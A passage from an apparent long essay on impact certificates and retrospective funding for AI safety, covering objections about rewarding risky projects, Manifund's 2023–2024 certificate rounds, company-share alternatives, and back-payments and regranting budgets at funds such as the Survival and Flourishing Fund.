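Impact Markets replied that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already promise to reward whatever they like, and that few investors would back a project that no major funder had said it wanted. This seems right for 2022, when the team could hardly find any retro funder, careful or not. But cheap projects need little encouragement. If investors see only a 10% chance that a careless funder with $1 million will turn up, the certificate in the example is worth $10,000 instead of $100,000. Nobody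 would then spend $60,000 on the project, but someone might well spend $3,000 worth of time on an article with similar odds, and articles are much of what AI safety researchers produce.

### Judging a project's total effects

A retro funder could also subtract a project's harm from its good before deciding what to pay. GiveWiki did something similar by asking evaluators to estimate what they would pay to bring a good paper into existence or to undo a harmful one.

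Subtracting the harm lowers the price of a project with a good main result and bad side effects. It doesn't discourage a gamble that either succeeds or fails outright, because a certificate for a project with a total of −50 is still worth zero. GiveWiki's donor scores could in principle discourage such gambles, because the formula subtracts points from everyone who supported a project that evaluators score negatively. A donor who values her ranking then has a reason to avoid the project. However, no project on the November 2023 list had a negative total, and a low ranking would harm a donor much less than a serious accident would harm the world.

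Another commenter proposed that everyone seeking retrospective funding should put down a deposit, which the retro funder would destroy if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of $45,000 would be enough to make the gamble unprofitable. The investor would lose it 90% of the time, an average loss of $40,500, slightly more than her expected profit.

Deposits work well here because the harm is likely. Suppose instead that a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1% chance of doing 10,000 units of harm and otherwise no effect. Its average effect is −90 units, far worse than the first project's, but its certificate is still worth $100,000. The investor would lose her deposit only 1% of the time, so it would have to exceed $4 million to cancel a $40,000 profit. A researcher who can't afford to spend $20,000 of her own money can't put down $4 million, and neither can most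 of her potential backers. The deposit would also deter good projects with any small risk of harm.

Other commenters suggested compulsory insurance, with a trusted board to decide afterwards how much harm a project had done. The insurer would have to estimate the danger in advance. This could work better than a deposit, because an insurer can spread a rare loss over many customers. But no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, and researchers would have to buy the policy at the start of a project, when few expect to sell a certificate.

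### Barring risky projects

The founders could also refuse to list dangerous work. In 2022 Impact Markets pointed out that it ran the marketplace on its own server and could delete any certificate or shut the marketplace down. It offered to set up a committee, including Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, to approve projects. GiveWiki later reviewed every project and removed any that seemed harmful.

This is probably the most practical safeguard, and it may be enough for a small site that mostly lists papers and events. But its operators have to predict which projects will do harm, the kind of judgement a market was supposed to leave to investors. A team member said the riskiest submission in the 2022 contest was perhaps an essay on the future of nuclear war, because it might give ideas to people with bad intentions. He hadn't yet read it in detail, and thought it might also be the most valuable entry.

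Screening also covers only one site. Drescher compared the site to a new bazaar that keeps out thieves, which doesn't add to theft because thieves can sell stolen goods elsewhere. One of the objectors replied that there was no large market for finished work on extreme risks, so a successful one would attract people who would otherwise never have thought of being paid this way, and others might copy it with fewer checks. The founders first planned to issue certificates on a blockchain, where nobody could have withdrawn them, but gave this up partly for safety.

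The people who decide may also have money at stake. If they could sell certificates for having set up the market, they would profit if it went well and lose nothing if it did great harm, so they would be making the same gamble. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommended that funders pay for work on impact markets only with grants. Impact Markets promised not to enter its own certificates in contests it judged, but it wanted to keep rewarding people who found solutions to the market's problems.

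### Whether grants have the same flaw

Several commenters said that these problems weren't new, because grantees aren't penalized for the harm they do either, and one misguided grant-maker can fund a bad project that every other funder has turned down. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt had already conceded the second point.

However, a grant-maker who cares about the result counts the harm. She values the project in the table at −35 and refuses it, while an investor values its certificate at +10 and buys it. The grant-maker may misjudge the odds, but she has no financial reason to ignore them. Her grantee usually receives the same salary whatever happens, so the grantee has less to gain from a gamble than a researcher who owns half of a certificate.

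Prizes are a closer comparison. A prize can't fall below zero either, so the objection applies to every retrospective reward that people expect. Impact Markets called its market a type of prize contest and observed that long-running prizes don't seem to cause catastrophes. The AI safety contests so far have mostly judged written work or test questions within months, and their largest award was $50,000, so harm had little time to develop and entrants had little reason to risk it. The danger grows with the size of the payment, and impact markets need large payments, because a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed has to pay at least ten times a project's cost for each success.

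Commenters also compared certificates with shares in a company, whose owners can lose only what they put in. Governments accept this because people would otherwise start too few businesses. One reply was that a start-up with a bad product usually fails, and the people it harms can sue. Neither protection helps much once somebody has published a dangerous idea.

All of these arguments are about incentives. When a reader asked for a real case of a well-intentioned person going ahead with a harmful project that others had wisely refused, one author could offer only the unproven possibility that COVID-19 came from research meant to prevent pandemics. Impact Markets never attracted enough money to provide evidence either way.

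Another reader asked whether the harm would outweigh the benefit of the good projects a market would add. The paper's defenders replied that no grant-maker had chosen the added projects, which makes them more likely than most to be harmful. The founders believed that grant-makers had never looked at many of them, since a foundation can't study every request for $10,000. Both are probably true of some projects. Investors would pay the same for the harmful gamble in the table, worth −35, as for the harmless long shot, worth +10. With projects like these, a market would need to fund at least seven harmless long shots for every two harmful gambles to break even, before counting the projects' costs.

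## Manifund's impact certificates, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Drescher's team, Manifund, an American charity that grew out of the prediction market site Manifold Markets, had a retro funder from the start. In 2023 Scott Alexander promised $20,000 of his own money to reward successful projects. Investors backed 18 projects, and he paid the rewards later that year. Manifund has since used certificates in several other rounds, including one with AI safety projects.

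Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, and Rachel Weinberg wrote the first version of the site in under two weeks. Chen writes in Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* that Alexander disliked choosing winners in his first round of grants and wanted someone else to do it. Chen hoped small demonstrations would persuade larger funders.

### Selling half a project

A founder on Manifund describes a project, says how much money it needs and offers investors a share of whatever retro funders later pay for it. Suppose she needs $10,000 and sells half of the project for that sum, which values the whole project at $20,000. If a retro funder later pays $30,000, the investors receive $15,000 and she receives the other $15,000. If nobody pays, the investors lose their $10,000. She owes them nothing, and their money has already covered her costs. The investors break even when the chance of payment,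 $P$, satisfies

$$P \times \$15{,}000 = \$10{,}000$$

so they need a two in three chance. If they have to wait a year and want 10% for doing so, they need 73%.

The investors would accept a riskier project if she sold them more of it. If she sold all of it for $10,000, a one in three chance would be enough, but then she would gain nothing by doing the work well. The founder has to decide how much to sell before anyone knows what the project is worth, and several founders in the 2023 round got it wrong.

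### Eighteen forecasting projects

In *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander invited projects that would improve people's knowledge of the future, such as studies of forecasting or tools for prediction markets. He would pay out three times what the investors had put in, up to $20,000, and divide it in proportion to the judges' valuations. In his example, three projects raise $5,000 each, and the judges value them at $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000. The payments are $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. The second project's investors lose $1,000 even though the judges think it was worth four times what it cost, because the buyer's budget is fixed.

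Only accredited investors could take part, because lawyers had told FTX's Future Fund that a market limited to them was legal. Alexander didn't fully trust the lawyers, who he thought had worked for FTX, so he promised to refund up to $20,000 if the government stopped the experiment.

Five judges, including Alexander, valued the projects in the autumn, and he offered the median valuation for each certificate. According to his *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, investors had spent $33,220, and the medians totaled $21,125. Only one project made its investors a profit. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

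| Project | Investors paid | Investors received | Founder received for shares kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Morawski's rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 for 100% | $7,500 | Nothing |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | $3,306 for 66% (largest investor) | $6,072 | $2,024 |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets on Manifold | $4,000 for 75% | $6,900 | $2,300 |
| David Rhys-Bernard's paper on long-run forecasts | $3,000 for nearly 100% | $2,000 | 66 cents |

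The first three projects received more than four fifths of the money. Two of them made a profit only because the organisers paid more than the judges' median, which no investor could have counted on. Founders who had kept shares received at least $4,300 of the payments, so the investors as a group got back at most about $26,800, a loss of nearly a fifth.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Chen argued that one project distorted these figures. Investors had put $8,000 into subsidising markets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site, and $7,400 of that came from a relative of the founder. Excluding that $7,400, investors put in about $25,800, so at best they roughly broke even.

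Morawski had sold his whole project for $300, so all of the $7,500 went to his investor. He had expected about ten students and got sixty. Alexander invited him to ask for some of his other expenses back. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style page of prediction market forecasts, because its founder valued it too high, at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the most successful projects in the round. Alexander pointed out that an ordinary grant would have covered the cost without anyone agreeing on a valuation.

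### Judges who had to predict

Devansh Mehta was building a system of certificates for investigative journalism in India. Four of the five judges valued his work so far at fairly low sums. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, then the highest-ranked forecaster on Manifold, valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges had given all 18 projects together. The median valuation was $1,000.

Abramovitch said in the comments that he saw a 5–10% chance of the project being worth over $1 million. Chen found it ludicrous to say the project was certainly worth $50,000, but thought a 5% chance of $1 million was fairly reasonable. Abramovitch was following the judges' instructions, which were to consider what an unfinished project's current state suggested about its future results. Using the median protects the buyer from one eccentric judge, but it also ignores how high that judge's valuation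 is. If Abramovitch had said $50,000 and the other four judges $1,000 each, the median would have been $1,000 and the average $10,800.

Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta and the idea of impact markets. Certificates were supposed to spare funders from predicting which projects would succeed, but the judges were still making predictions, with the usual doubts about strange and ambitious plans. Alexander let Mehta and Mehta's main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and a later valuation of anywhere from $0 to $10,000. Waiting had the higher expected payout for anyone who thought the chance of receiving the full amount was above one in ten.

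The same problem affected the most profitable project. Morawski's classes had finished their first term, but their value depended on what the students would do later. Alexander tried assuming that 5% of the students over three years would become committed members of the rationalist or effective altruism communities, and that half of those would have joined anyway. After a few more such steps he arrived at $100,000, which he didn't trust. Most of the judges valued the classes at between $5,000 and $10,000. One reader thought it a parody that a panel of rationalists had found classes in rationalism so valuable without seeing any final outcomes. Alexander answered that the test was meant to be quick, so he couldn't wait for the students to graduate and start careers. He compared the purchase to an investor's sale of shares in a company that is still growing.

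An early payment date also affects which projects investors choose. The reader who made the joke argued that if buyers have a limited budget and pay after six months, investors will favour projects that show results within six months, even if slower ones are better. He thought most of the money for work on extinction risks should come much later. But investors then have to wait longer, which increases $t$ in the break-even formula.

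### Guessing what the buyer wants

Alexander and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The Polymarket subsidies, the best-funded project, ran without problems, but the judges couldn't see why they were better than the many markets already on Polymarket. Alexander called the disagreement pretty damning, since the market was supposed to find projects that the buyers would value. He gave the trial four out of ten. Chen gave it six, and said it had moved him towards thinking that early projects might do better with an organisation that chooses them carefully than with a competitive market.

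One reader proposed that the judges write a short first impression of every project, so investors could focus on whether it would succeed. Alexander replied that his previous grants round had drawn 500 applications, and that writing something about each would take longer than judging them in the usual way. Another reader suggested charging for the impressions, so judges would write them only when investors thought they were worth the fee.

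A third commenter explained that the guessing is wasteful because investors who don't know the buyer's tastes face an extra risk, and the buyer has to pay them more to accept it. That extra money produces nothing, since the buyer already knew his own tastes. With many buyers, the risk would shrink because an investor could rely on somebody wanting a good project. Alexander had also hoped for many buyers, but in 2023 there was only one, who had a fixed budget and made all his purchases on the same date.

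Another obstacle was that investors had better uses for their money. A reader who paid tax at about 50% noted that he could nearly double the effect of his money by donating it to a charity instead, and that anyone who wanted a profit would probably do better in the stock market.

### Essays and community projects

Manifund next tried certificates for Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI. The archive page *Manifund* reprints Alexander's example of such a sale. An author thinks she has a 10% chance of a $50,000 prize, so her entry is worth $5,000 to her. An investor who thinks her chance is 20% values it at $10,000, and both are happy with a sale at $7,500.

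In its review of 2023, Manifund rated this experiment two out of ten. It had asked for the organiser's approval too late for an official partnership, and only five authors turned their essays into certificates, none of whom won. Investors would also have bought the certificates after the essays were finished, so an author could have used the sale to insure against losing, but not to pay for the weeks of writing.

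The Manifold Community Fund ran from late 2023 to February 2024, with Manifold as the buyer of projects useful to its users. Manifund planned three monthly payments of about $10,000, hoping that frequent money would give founders better feedback. But the buyers valued only the work done so far, while the owners of the certificates expected them to be worth more once the projects were finished, so nobody accepted an offer until the last month. The fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects.

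Manifund also added an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for buying or selling. Prices were too high, perhaps because sceptics who owned no shares couldn't bet against a project. Judging took a long time and wasn't much fun. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the last valuations were a month late.

Manifund (2024) concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well for the Community Fund, because the best projects had received no money from investors. An essay competition with the newsletter ChinaTalk offered $6,000 in prizes but attracted no investors, and the certificates confused the competitors.

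### The market attached to ACX Grants 2024

For his next full round of grants, Alexander first chose the projects he wanted, then sent others to the market. He directed $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 projects, an average of about $41,000 each. About 140 of the remaining applicants qualified for the market and said they were interested, but only 44 had signed the documents when it opened, and more than 50 eventually did. Investors funded 12 of these projects to the minimum their founders needed, for a total of about $50,000, or roughly $4,200 each.

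The investors bought about a quarter share in the 12 projects, at a combined valuation of around $200,000. Retro funders would therefore have to pay about $200,000 for the projects before the investors as a group got their money back.

Alexander deliberately sent AI safety proposals to the market. He was reluctant to fund them himself because he found them hard to judge and might have conflicts of interest. Alexander (2024) told applicants in *ACX Grants Results 2024* that he could not fully evaluate several alignment proposals and had passed on them. Manifund's partners screened out projects that might do severe harm, in response to the objection that certificates reward harmful gambles.

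At least four of the 12 funded projects related to AI, though none of these four was technical alignment research. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists the first year of AI Safety Tokyo and the distribution of copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore, which its backers at Manifund saw as a way to interest people in alignment. It also lists a set of educational videos, one of them on AI risk. Investors funded a public online Turing test too, in which people try to tell a language model from a human.

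Manifund changed its rules so that anyone could buy certificates, with the proceeds returned as credit that investors could only give to charity. This removed the need for accredited investors, but gave people hoping to make money little reason to invest. When too few people invested, the donor Anton Makiievskyi gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and later added $5,000 to the budget of one who had written especially thoughtful comments. This $17,000 was about a third of everything invested. The volunteers enjoyed the work and gave founders useful comments, though some disliked being asked to seek a profit and some found the auction and the shares extremely confusing. Manifund called this part of the round a huge success, though it was closer to regranting than to a market.

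### Five retro funders and no reported payments

Manifund (2024) named five retro funders, whose usual giving made the round look much better financed than the one in 2023.

| Retro funder | Usual giving a year | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants 2025 | $1–2 million a round | New ways to change complex systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2–33 million | The long-term survival of sentient life |
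| Long-Term Future Fund | $1–5 million | Global catastrophic risks, especially AI and pandemics |
| Animal Welfare Fund | $0.5–3 million | Non-human animals |
| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $1–3 million | Projects that support the effective altruism community |

These are the funds' whole budgets, not sums set aside for certificates. The funds had expressed interest in paying for successful projects but had not promised any particular amount. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) lists only four of them, omitting the Animal Welfare Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were the natural buyers for AI safety projects.

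Under the plan in Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, Manifund would send each retrospective funder the project descriptions and the founders' updates at the end of 2024. Each funder would value the projects by its own method and make offers, which the investors could accept or refuse.

By the summer of 2025 this had not happened, at least at Alexander's own fund. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)*, Alexander (2025) joked that he had forgotten the certificate holders until Chen reminded him the month before, and gave them a form to request payment. That October, in *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander (2025) announced 42 new grants and added that he hadn't got to the certificates yet. Neither he nor Manifund has reported a payment by any of the other four funds, and Chen's 2026 essay on impact markets gives no results for the round. The investors' return is therefore unknown,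 as is the amount, if any, that AI safety projects received.

Even if the funds paid later, founders and investors waited much longer than the year they had expected, and the silence lowers $q$ for anyone thinking of investing in the next round.

### How much should a retro funder pay?

Alexander had given the five funds a pricing rule. Suppose the Long-Term Future Fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference and it goes well, the fund should buy the certificate for $40,000, because a successful conference is worth twice as much as a 50% chance of one.

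Under this rule, investors who agree with the fund about the odds make no profit on average. Half the time they receive $40,000 for their $20,000, and the other half they receive nothing. If they also need a 10% return for waiting a year and see only an 80% chance that the fund will pay, they would need $55,000 to break even. One commenter on the announcement, who had discussed the design with Alexander, worried that investors were taking risks without being paid for them. They profit on average only when they know something the fund doesn't, for instance that the organiser is unusually reliable and the real chance of success is 80%.

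Another commenter had the opposite worry, that investors would take all the gains. In the commenter's example, Alice's project costs $1 and will certainly be worth $10 to a funder. A grant-maker would pay $1 and be $9 better off, but a retro funder who pays for the full value would pay $10 and gain nothing. One of the market's defenders answered that Alexander's rule avoids this, because the fund would have made a $1 grant and success was certain, so it pays $1.

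The commenter then asked about Bob, whose project costs $10. The funder sees a 1% chance that the project will be worth $100 and a 99% chance that it will be worth nothing. Its expected value is $1, so the funder refuses to fund it. An investor with better information pays for it, and it succeeds. Alexander's rule doesn't determine how much the funder should then pay, because the funder would never have made a grant that it could now scale up. The defender thought the funder should pay $100, but said each fund would decide for itself.

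Bob's case is the important one because the market existed to fund projects that grant-makers had mistakenly rejected. If funds pay generously for such projects, they give up the surplus, but if they pay only for projects they would have funded anyway, the investors are unnecessary. Investors in 2024 had to commit money without knowing which rule each fund would follow.

Letting the grant-maker choose first does reduce the cost of being generous. Alexander had already picked the projects he thought were bargains, so if an investor found a good one among those he rejected, and he agreed a year later, the investor had judged that project better than he had. But this left investors with projects that Manifund described as not obviously good, in fields too different to compare easily.

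### From seven out of ten to an empty session

At the end of 2023, Manifund rated its impact certificates seven out of ten. It said they worked as intended but had not yet found a use people really wanted. It thought retro funders were the hardest to recruit, since most donors think in terms of future work. It also thought investors needed the skill and dedication of grant evaluators. Still, it called certificates its most exciting project. Certificates accounted for $45,000 of the $2.06 million it sent to projects that year. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million, and most of Manifund's money moved through regranting.

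A few months later Manifund was less excited. It had struggled to interest investors and had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

In 2026 Chen offered to lead a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. In the essay that followed, he concluded that small trials had not been worth their complexity, because people with the judgement of a good early investor are scarce and the cost of coordinating everyone is large compared with a $5,000 project. He still called impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale, and thought language models might make unusual projects cheaper to price.

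The two assessments differ more about scale than theory. In 2023 Chen expected small rounds to prove the idea and attract large buyers. By 2026 he thought they had mostly measured the overhead. That is a fair description of the 2023 round, whose $20,000 budget had to support legal checks, a website, an auction and five judges. But the 2024 round had much richer prospective buyers, and its main difficulty, which larger sums alone would not fix, was that their payments were uncertain and late.

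### Companies instead of certificates

In the comments under *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen proposed using ordinary companies instead of inventing financial instruments. The founder of a charitable project forms either an ordinary US corporation or a public benefit corporation, which also commits itself to a public purpose. Smaller funders, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, buy shares early. If the work turns out well, a large funder such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) pays the company a prize or buys its results. The large funder can instead buy shares at a higher price, with an offer that lets the early investors sell theirs.

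In the $10,000 project example, the founder would sell half of the company instead of half of a certificate. A $30,000 prize would again be worth about $15,000 to the early funders, before tax.

Company shares solve several problems of earlier schemes. The Impact Purchase couldn't decide whether an employee or an employer owned the credit for their work. A company owns what its staff produce under their contracts, and it can give them shares as part of their pay. Company shares also avoid the legal doubts that GiveWiki faced over certificates, and they need no explaining to investors. Manifold's early proposal, *The solution to public goods funding*, imagined charities selling shares in their future donations so that GiveWell could attract an experienced executive from business, which a company can already do with its own shares.

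Tax is one cost. If the company deducts its $10,000 of spending from the $30,000 prize and pays the 21% US federal rate on the rest, it keeps $25,800. The investors' half is then $12,900, so they need a 78% chance of payment to break even, instead of 67%. Donors also can't deduct what they pay for shares, as they can with a gift to charity.

Companies are most useful where the work can earn money in some other way, because investors may then profit even if no philanthropist ever pays for the results. Alexander estimated that start-ups from his first two rounds of grants were worth about $50 million in total, although he had chosen the projects for their charitable value. In 2025 he planned to replace some grants with agreements that would give his programme a claim to shares if a project became a successful company, and to spend any proceeds on later grants. He expected these agreements to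 require legal work, and to create conflicts of interest if his fund wanted to support a company's competitors.

Only about a fifth of those grants went to people trying to build such companies. In AI safety, a firm that tests models for security flaws may find customers among AI developers, but nobody is likely to buy a proof about corrigibility or a report arguing that a popular safety method doesn't work. A company that does this kind of research still needs a philanthropist to pay at the end, so its shares are worth no more than a certificate would be. A commenter told Chen that his plan was close to what they had always thought an impact market was, provided that the large funders made their rules for payment reasonably clear, which they had not done in 2024.

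A company that does both kinds of work may also drift towards the more profitable one. If its investors can earn more from a product for AI developers than from an uncertain prize for safety research, they have a reason to press for the product. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh its public purpose against this pressure, but investors' returns still depend on who is willing to buy. The value of shares, like that of certificates, cannot fall below zero.

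Forming a company makes little sense for a researcher who wants six months to write one paper. It doesn't help existing non-profits much either, and Chen acknowledges that much of the best AI safety work happens inside them. He proposes to demonstrate impact markets for such cases with imaginary dollars. Manifund would publish estimates of what work was worth, much as GiveWell began by publishing its analysis of charities. Manifund would start by comparing AI safety funds. If donors came to trust the estimates, they might pay according to them.

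One reader doubted that a market would lead to much work that wouldn't have happened anyway, and suggested limiting it to graduates of one fellowship. Chen thought this reasonable, though it comes close to a prize with a narrow set of entrants. The reader also suggested giving the best-performing grantees extra money to use as they like. Chen said Coefficient Giving was already doing more of this with organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and that this approach captured many of the benefits of an impact market. He would also have liked the early funders to get their money back.

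## Back-payments and track records inside grant funds

Chen wanted early funders to get their money back when a larger funder approves of what they backed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a similar rule, but it returns budgets to its early grant-makers instead of cash. Grant-makers also sometimes pay for finished work, and they often give more to people who have done well before. They do both within ordinary grant programmes, which handle far more money than the prizes and certificate rounds did.

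### The main funds in 2026

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Judging by its published grants, it gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and it may give about $1 billion in 2026. Its staff usually look for grantees themselves instead of waiting for applications.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller but publishes its recommendations. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million of Jaan Tallinn's money on the advice of twelve evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. For 2026 the fund planned on $20 million to $40 million. The 2026 grants on its list add up to about $25 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. About $9 million more is in matching pledges, which recipients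 get only if they raise money elsewhere. Some of the money goes to work outside AI, such as research on ageing.

Oliver Habryka, who sold shares in his party organising through the Impact Purchase, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026. Its first round is about $20 million, with recommendations due in late October. Each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their own field.

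The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 and made many small grants to individuals, is closing. Its managers will distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest will help start a new Transformative AI Fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the managers explains that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation rather than take over the old name.

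### Paying for finished work

Alex Lintz, who works on AI governance, asked for money on Manifund for work he had already done on communications strategy for AI safety, and for support while he changed career. Manifund listed the project as mostly retroactive funding. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR AI and once managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, used his regranting budget to give Lintz $38,952.

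Lintz received this payment after taking a career risk to start an organisation that did not work out. Gleave considered this outcome normal for new organisations, pointed to Lintz's record of good work and wanted him to try again.

Gleave also wrote that he "would not in general offer retroactive funding" for this kind of activity. He advised people to save enough to live on or secure funding before they start. He made an exception because Lintz had good reason to expect funding, which then fell through for somewhat arbitrary reasons outside Lintz's control.

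Gleave's exception works like insurance for people whose funders let them down. Suppose a founder needs $39,000 for a few months' work, and a funder has told her that a grant is 80% likely. If she starts before the decision, she risks an average loss of $7,800. If she believes somebody like Gleave would cover her loss in half of such cases, the average falls to $3,900, and she may decide not to wait. But the exception doesn't encourage a founder who has heard nothing from a funder.

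Slow decisions put many applicants in a similar position. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put about 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold because it was unsure how much money it would raise. One person who had applied at the end of April reported four months later that they had received no reply to two emails. The fund apologised. An applicant who is waiting can stop work or carry on at her own risk, and a back-payment would help only if she carried on.

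Larger back-payments are rare. When a reader suggested that funders pay generously for work completed before the application, Chen replied that Manifund had done this only on a small scale. He liked the idea and offered to help anyone with money try it, but Manifund itself has little discretionary money.

A funder who pays for finished work does not have to predict whether the applicant will complete it, but still has to judge what it was worth. Grant-makers are often unsure of this even when they look back at their own grants. Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $200,000 for Manifold's founders in early 2022. By June 2023 he thought the team was doing at least as well as he had expected, but he had become more confused about the grant's total value, partly because money was now scarcer. He was also still unsure how happy to be about a $71,000 grant for advice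 on regulating prediction markets, though he maintained that it had been a good bet at the time.

Like other retrospective rewards, back-payments can pay for work that would have happened anyway. Gleave's stated reasons for the payment include Lintz's expectation of funding and Lintz's next attempt, so the case for it did not depend on influencing work already done.

### Larger grants for a good record

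Grant-makers reward past work much more often by funding the same person's next project than by making back-payments. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Alexander Turner, a winner of the AI Alignment Prize, $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for another year of research.

Habryka, who recommended the last of these grants, strongly disagreed with much of Turner's research direction. He had expected the approach to be mostly fruitless, but Turner had produced more insight than he predicted. Habryka argued that it was more important to encourage work that showed him to be at least partly wrong than work whose effects he was already certain of. A grant-maker who relied only on his own forecasts would probably have turned Turner down.

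But Turner received the $220,000 to do more research, not as a prize to spend as he liked. If he had left the field, his record would presumably have earned him nothing from the fund. Grants like this therefore encourage good work mainly among people who want to keep doing it. Those are probably most of the people a safety funder hopes to encourage.

A track record is also harder to judge when few people understand the work. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda had won most of the third round of the AI Alignment Prize. He had read relatively little of the central work and had found nobody who could explain it simply, so he relied on references and her contributions to other discussions. Gleave gave $50,000 to Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. He was impressed by how quickly its founders had built a strong team, but he had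 not had time to evaluate the research in depth and asked others not to defer to him on it.

The reward can also be a grant with few restrictions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes all its 2026 grants as general support, either for a whole organisation or for a group or project within one. According to Chen, Coefficient Giving has also given Redwood Research and Resolution some unrestricted money.

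General support also makes it easier for a funder to be honest about what the money does. An organisation with flexible money of its own has a reason to ask funders for its most attractive project, because the grant frees its own money for something the funder likes less. Caleb Parikh, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, noticed this problem when he assessed a $72,827 request from the AI company Conjecture for a workshop in Japan. Because of this and his other doubts, he treated the workshop as about a quarter as cost-effective as he otherwise would have. A funder who gives general support has to judge the whole organisation, and its past work is a large part of the evidence.

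Established organisations could get most of the money because they have had the most time to build a record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to limit this by requiring a new application each time and changing its recommenders between rounds. Past funding does not guarantee a new grant. Manifund advises its regrantors to look for small projects, because large funders probably already know about an organisation that has raised over $1 million.

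Regrantors still use past work as a reason for funding. According to Manifund, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society might handle advanced AI. Ethan Perez added $100,000 and explained that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research. Perez could judge that influence directly, while a committee would have had to ask him about it.

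### Were the early grants good ones?

In 2023 four people used Manifund to give Timaeus its first $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant so far. While raising money for its 2026 programme, Manifund calculated that the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million if the early grants had bought shares and the later grants had set the price. That is 53 times the original sum and more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

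This is a useful way to compare early funders, since a grant-maker would rather have discovered Timaeus than a project nobody else wanted to fund. But the $160 million is a grant based on what Coefficient Giving expects Resolution to do, so it doesn't measure what Timaeus achieved with the first $143,000. If Coefficient Giving is wrong, the calculation credits Manifund for making the same mistake. The early funders also differ from shareholders because Coefficient Giving owes them no payment.

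Manifund's other examples have the same strengths and weaknesses. Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks researching AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and tested the welfare of an Anthropic model before its release. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". His comment is better evidence that the grant made a difference than the $2 million is. Manifund regrantors also gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, after Apollo had already received $2 million from larger funders. Manifund finds this case less exciting.

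Manifund chose its examples after asking an AI system, Claude, to rank all its past regrants. Evaluating hundreds of small grants this way takes little effort. The published examples are less helpful for deciding who deserves more money, because they are successes and a grant-maker's record also includes failed projects.

### Larger budgets for good grant-makers

Manifund calls regranting budgets "similar to retroactive funding for past good work", because it picks regrantors partly for what they have accomplished. In 2025 its first ten regrantors included three people whose own projects had received regrants, among them Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. Manifund compares these three to start-up founders who sell their companies and invest the proceeds in the next generation.

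A founder who sells a company can spend the proceeds on themselves, whereas a regrantor gets about $100,000 to give away. In return, Manifund would like regrantors to work at least five hours a month. Regranting may still appeal to researchers who care about which projects happen, but it doesn't compensate them for the time they spent on their earlier work.

For 2026, Manifund proposed to reward good grant-making as well as good research. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors budgets of $100,000 each and add money for those making exciting grants. With $5 million, it could give $200,000 each to 15 people who had proved themselves and $50,000 each to 20 others.

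The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives budgets, typically of $400,000, to people it calls speculators, who can recommend quick grants between its main rounds. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 speculators had about $20 million between them in February 2025, up from $4 million when the programme began.

In the fund's example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which reduces her budget to $150,000. The institute also enters the next main round. If that round's recommenders decide it should get $200,000 in total, it receives $150,000 more. If they decide on only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 but receives nothing more.

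The fund then works out how much to give back to Alice. Recommenders estimate the value of each dollar in the round compared with the most valuable dollar, which counts as $1. Suppose that by this measure Alice's $50,000 was worth $33,000. Tallinn chooses a total sum for refilling speculators' budgets, and the fund divides it in proportion to these values:

$$s_i = B\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

where $s_i$ is the amount returned for grant $i$, $v_i$ is the value of that grant and $B$ is the total that Tallinn has chosen. If $B$ is three times the combined value of all the grants, Alice gets back $99,000 and her budget becomes $249,000. At the same multiple, other judgements would give these results.

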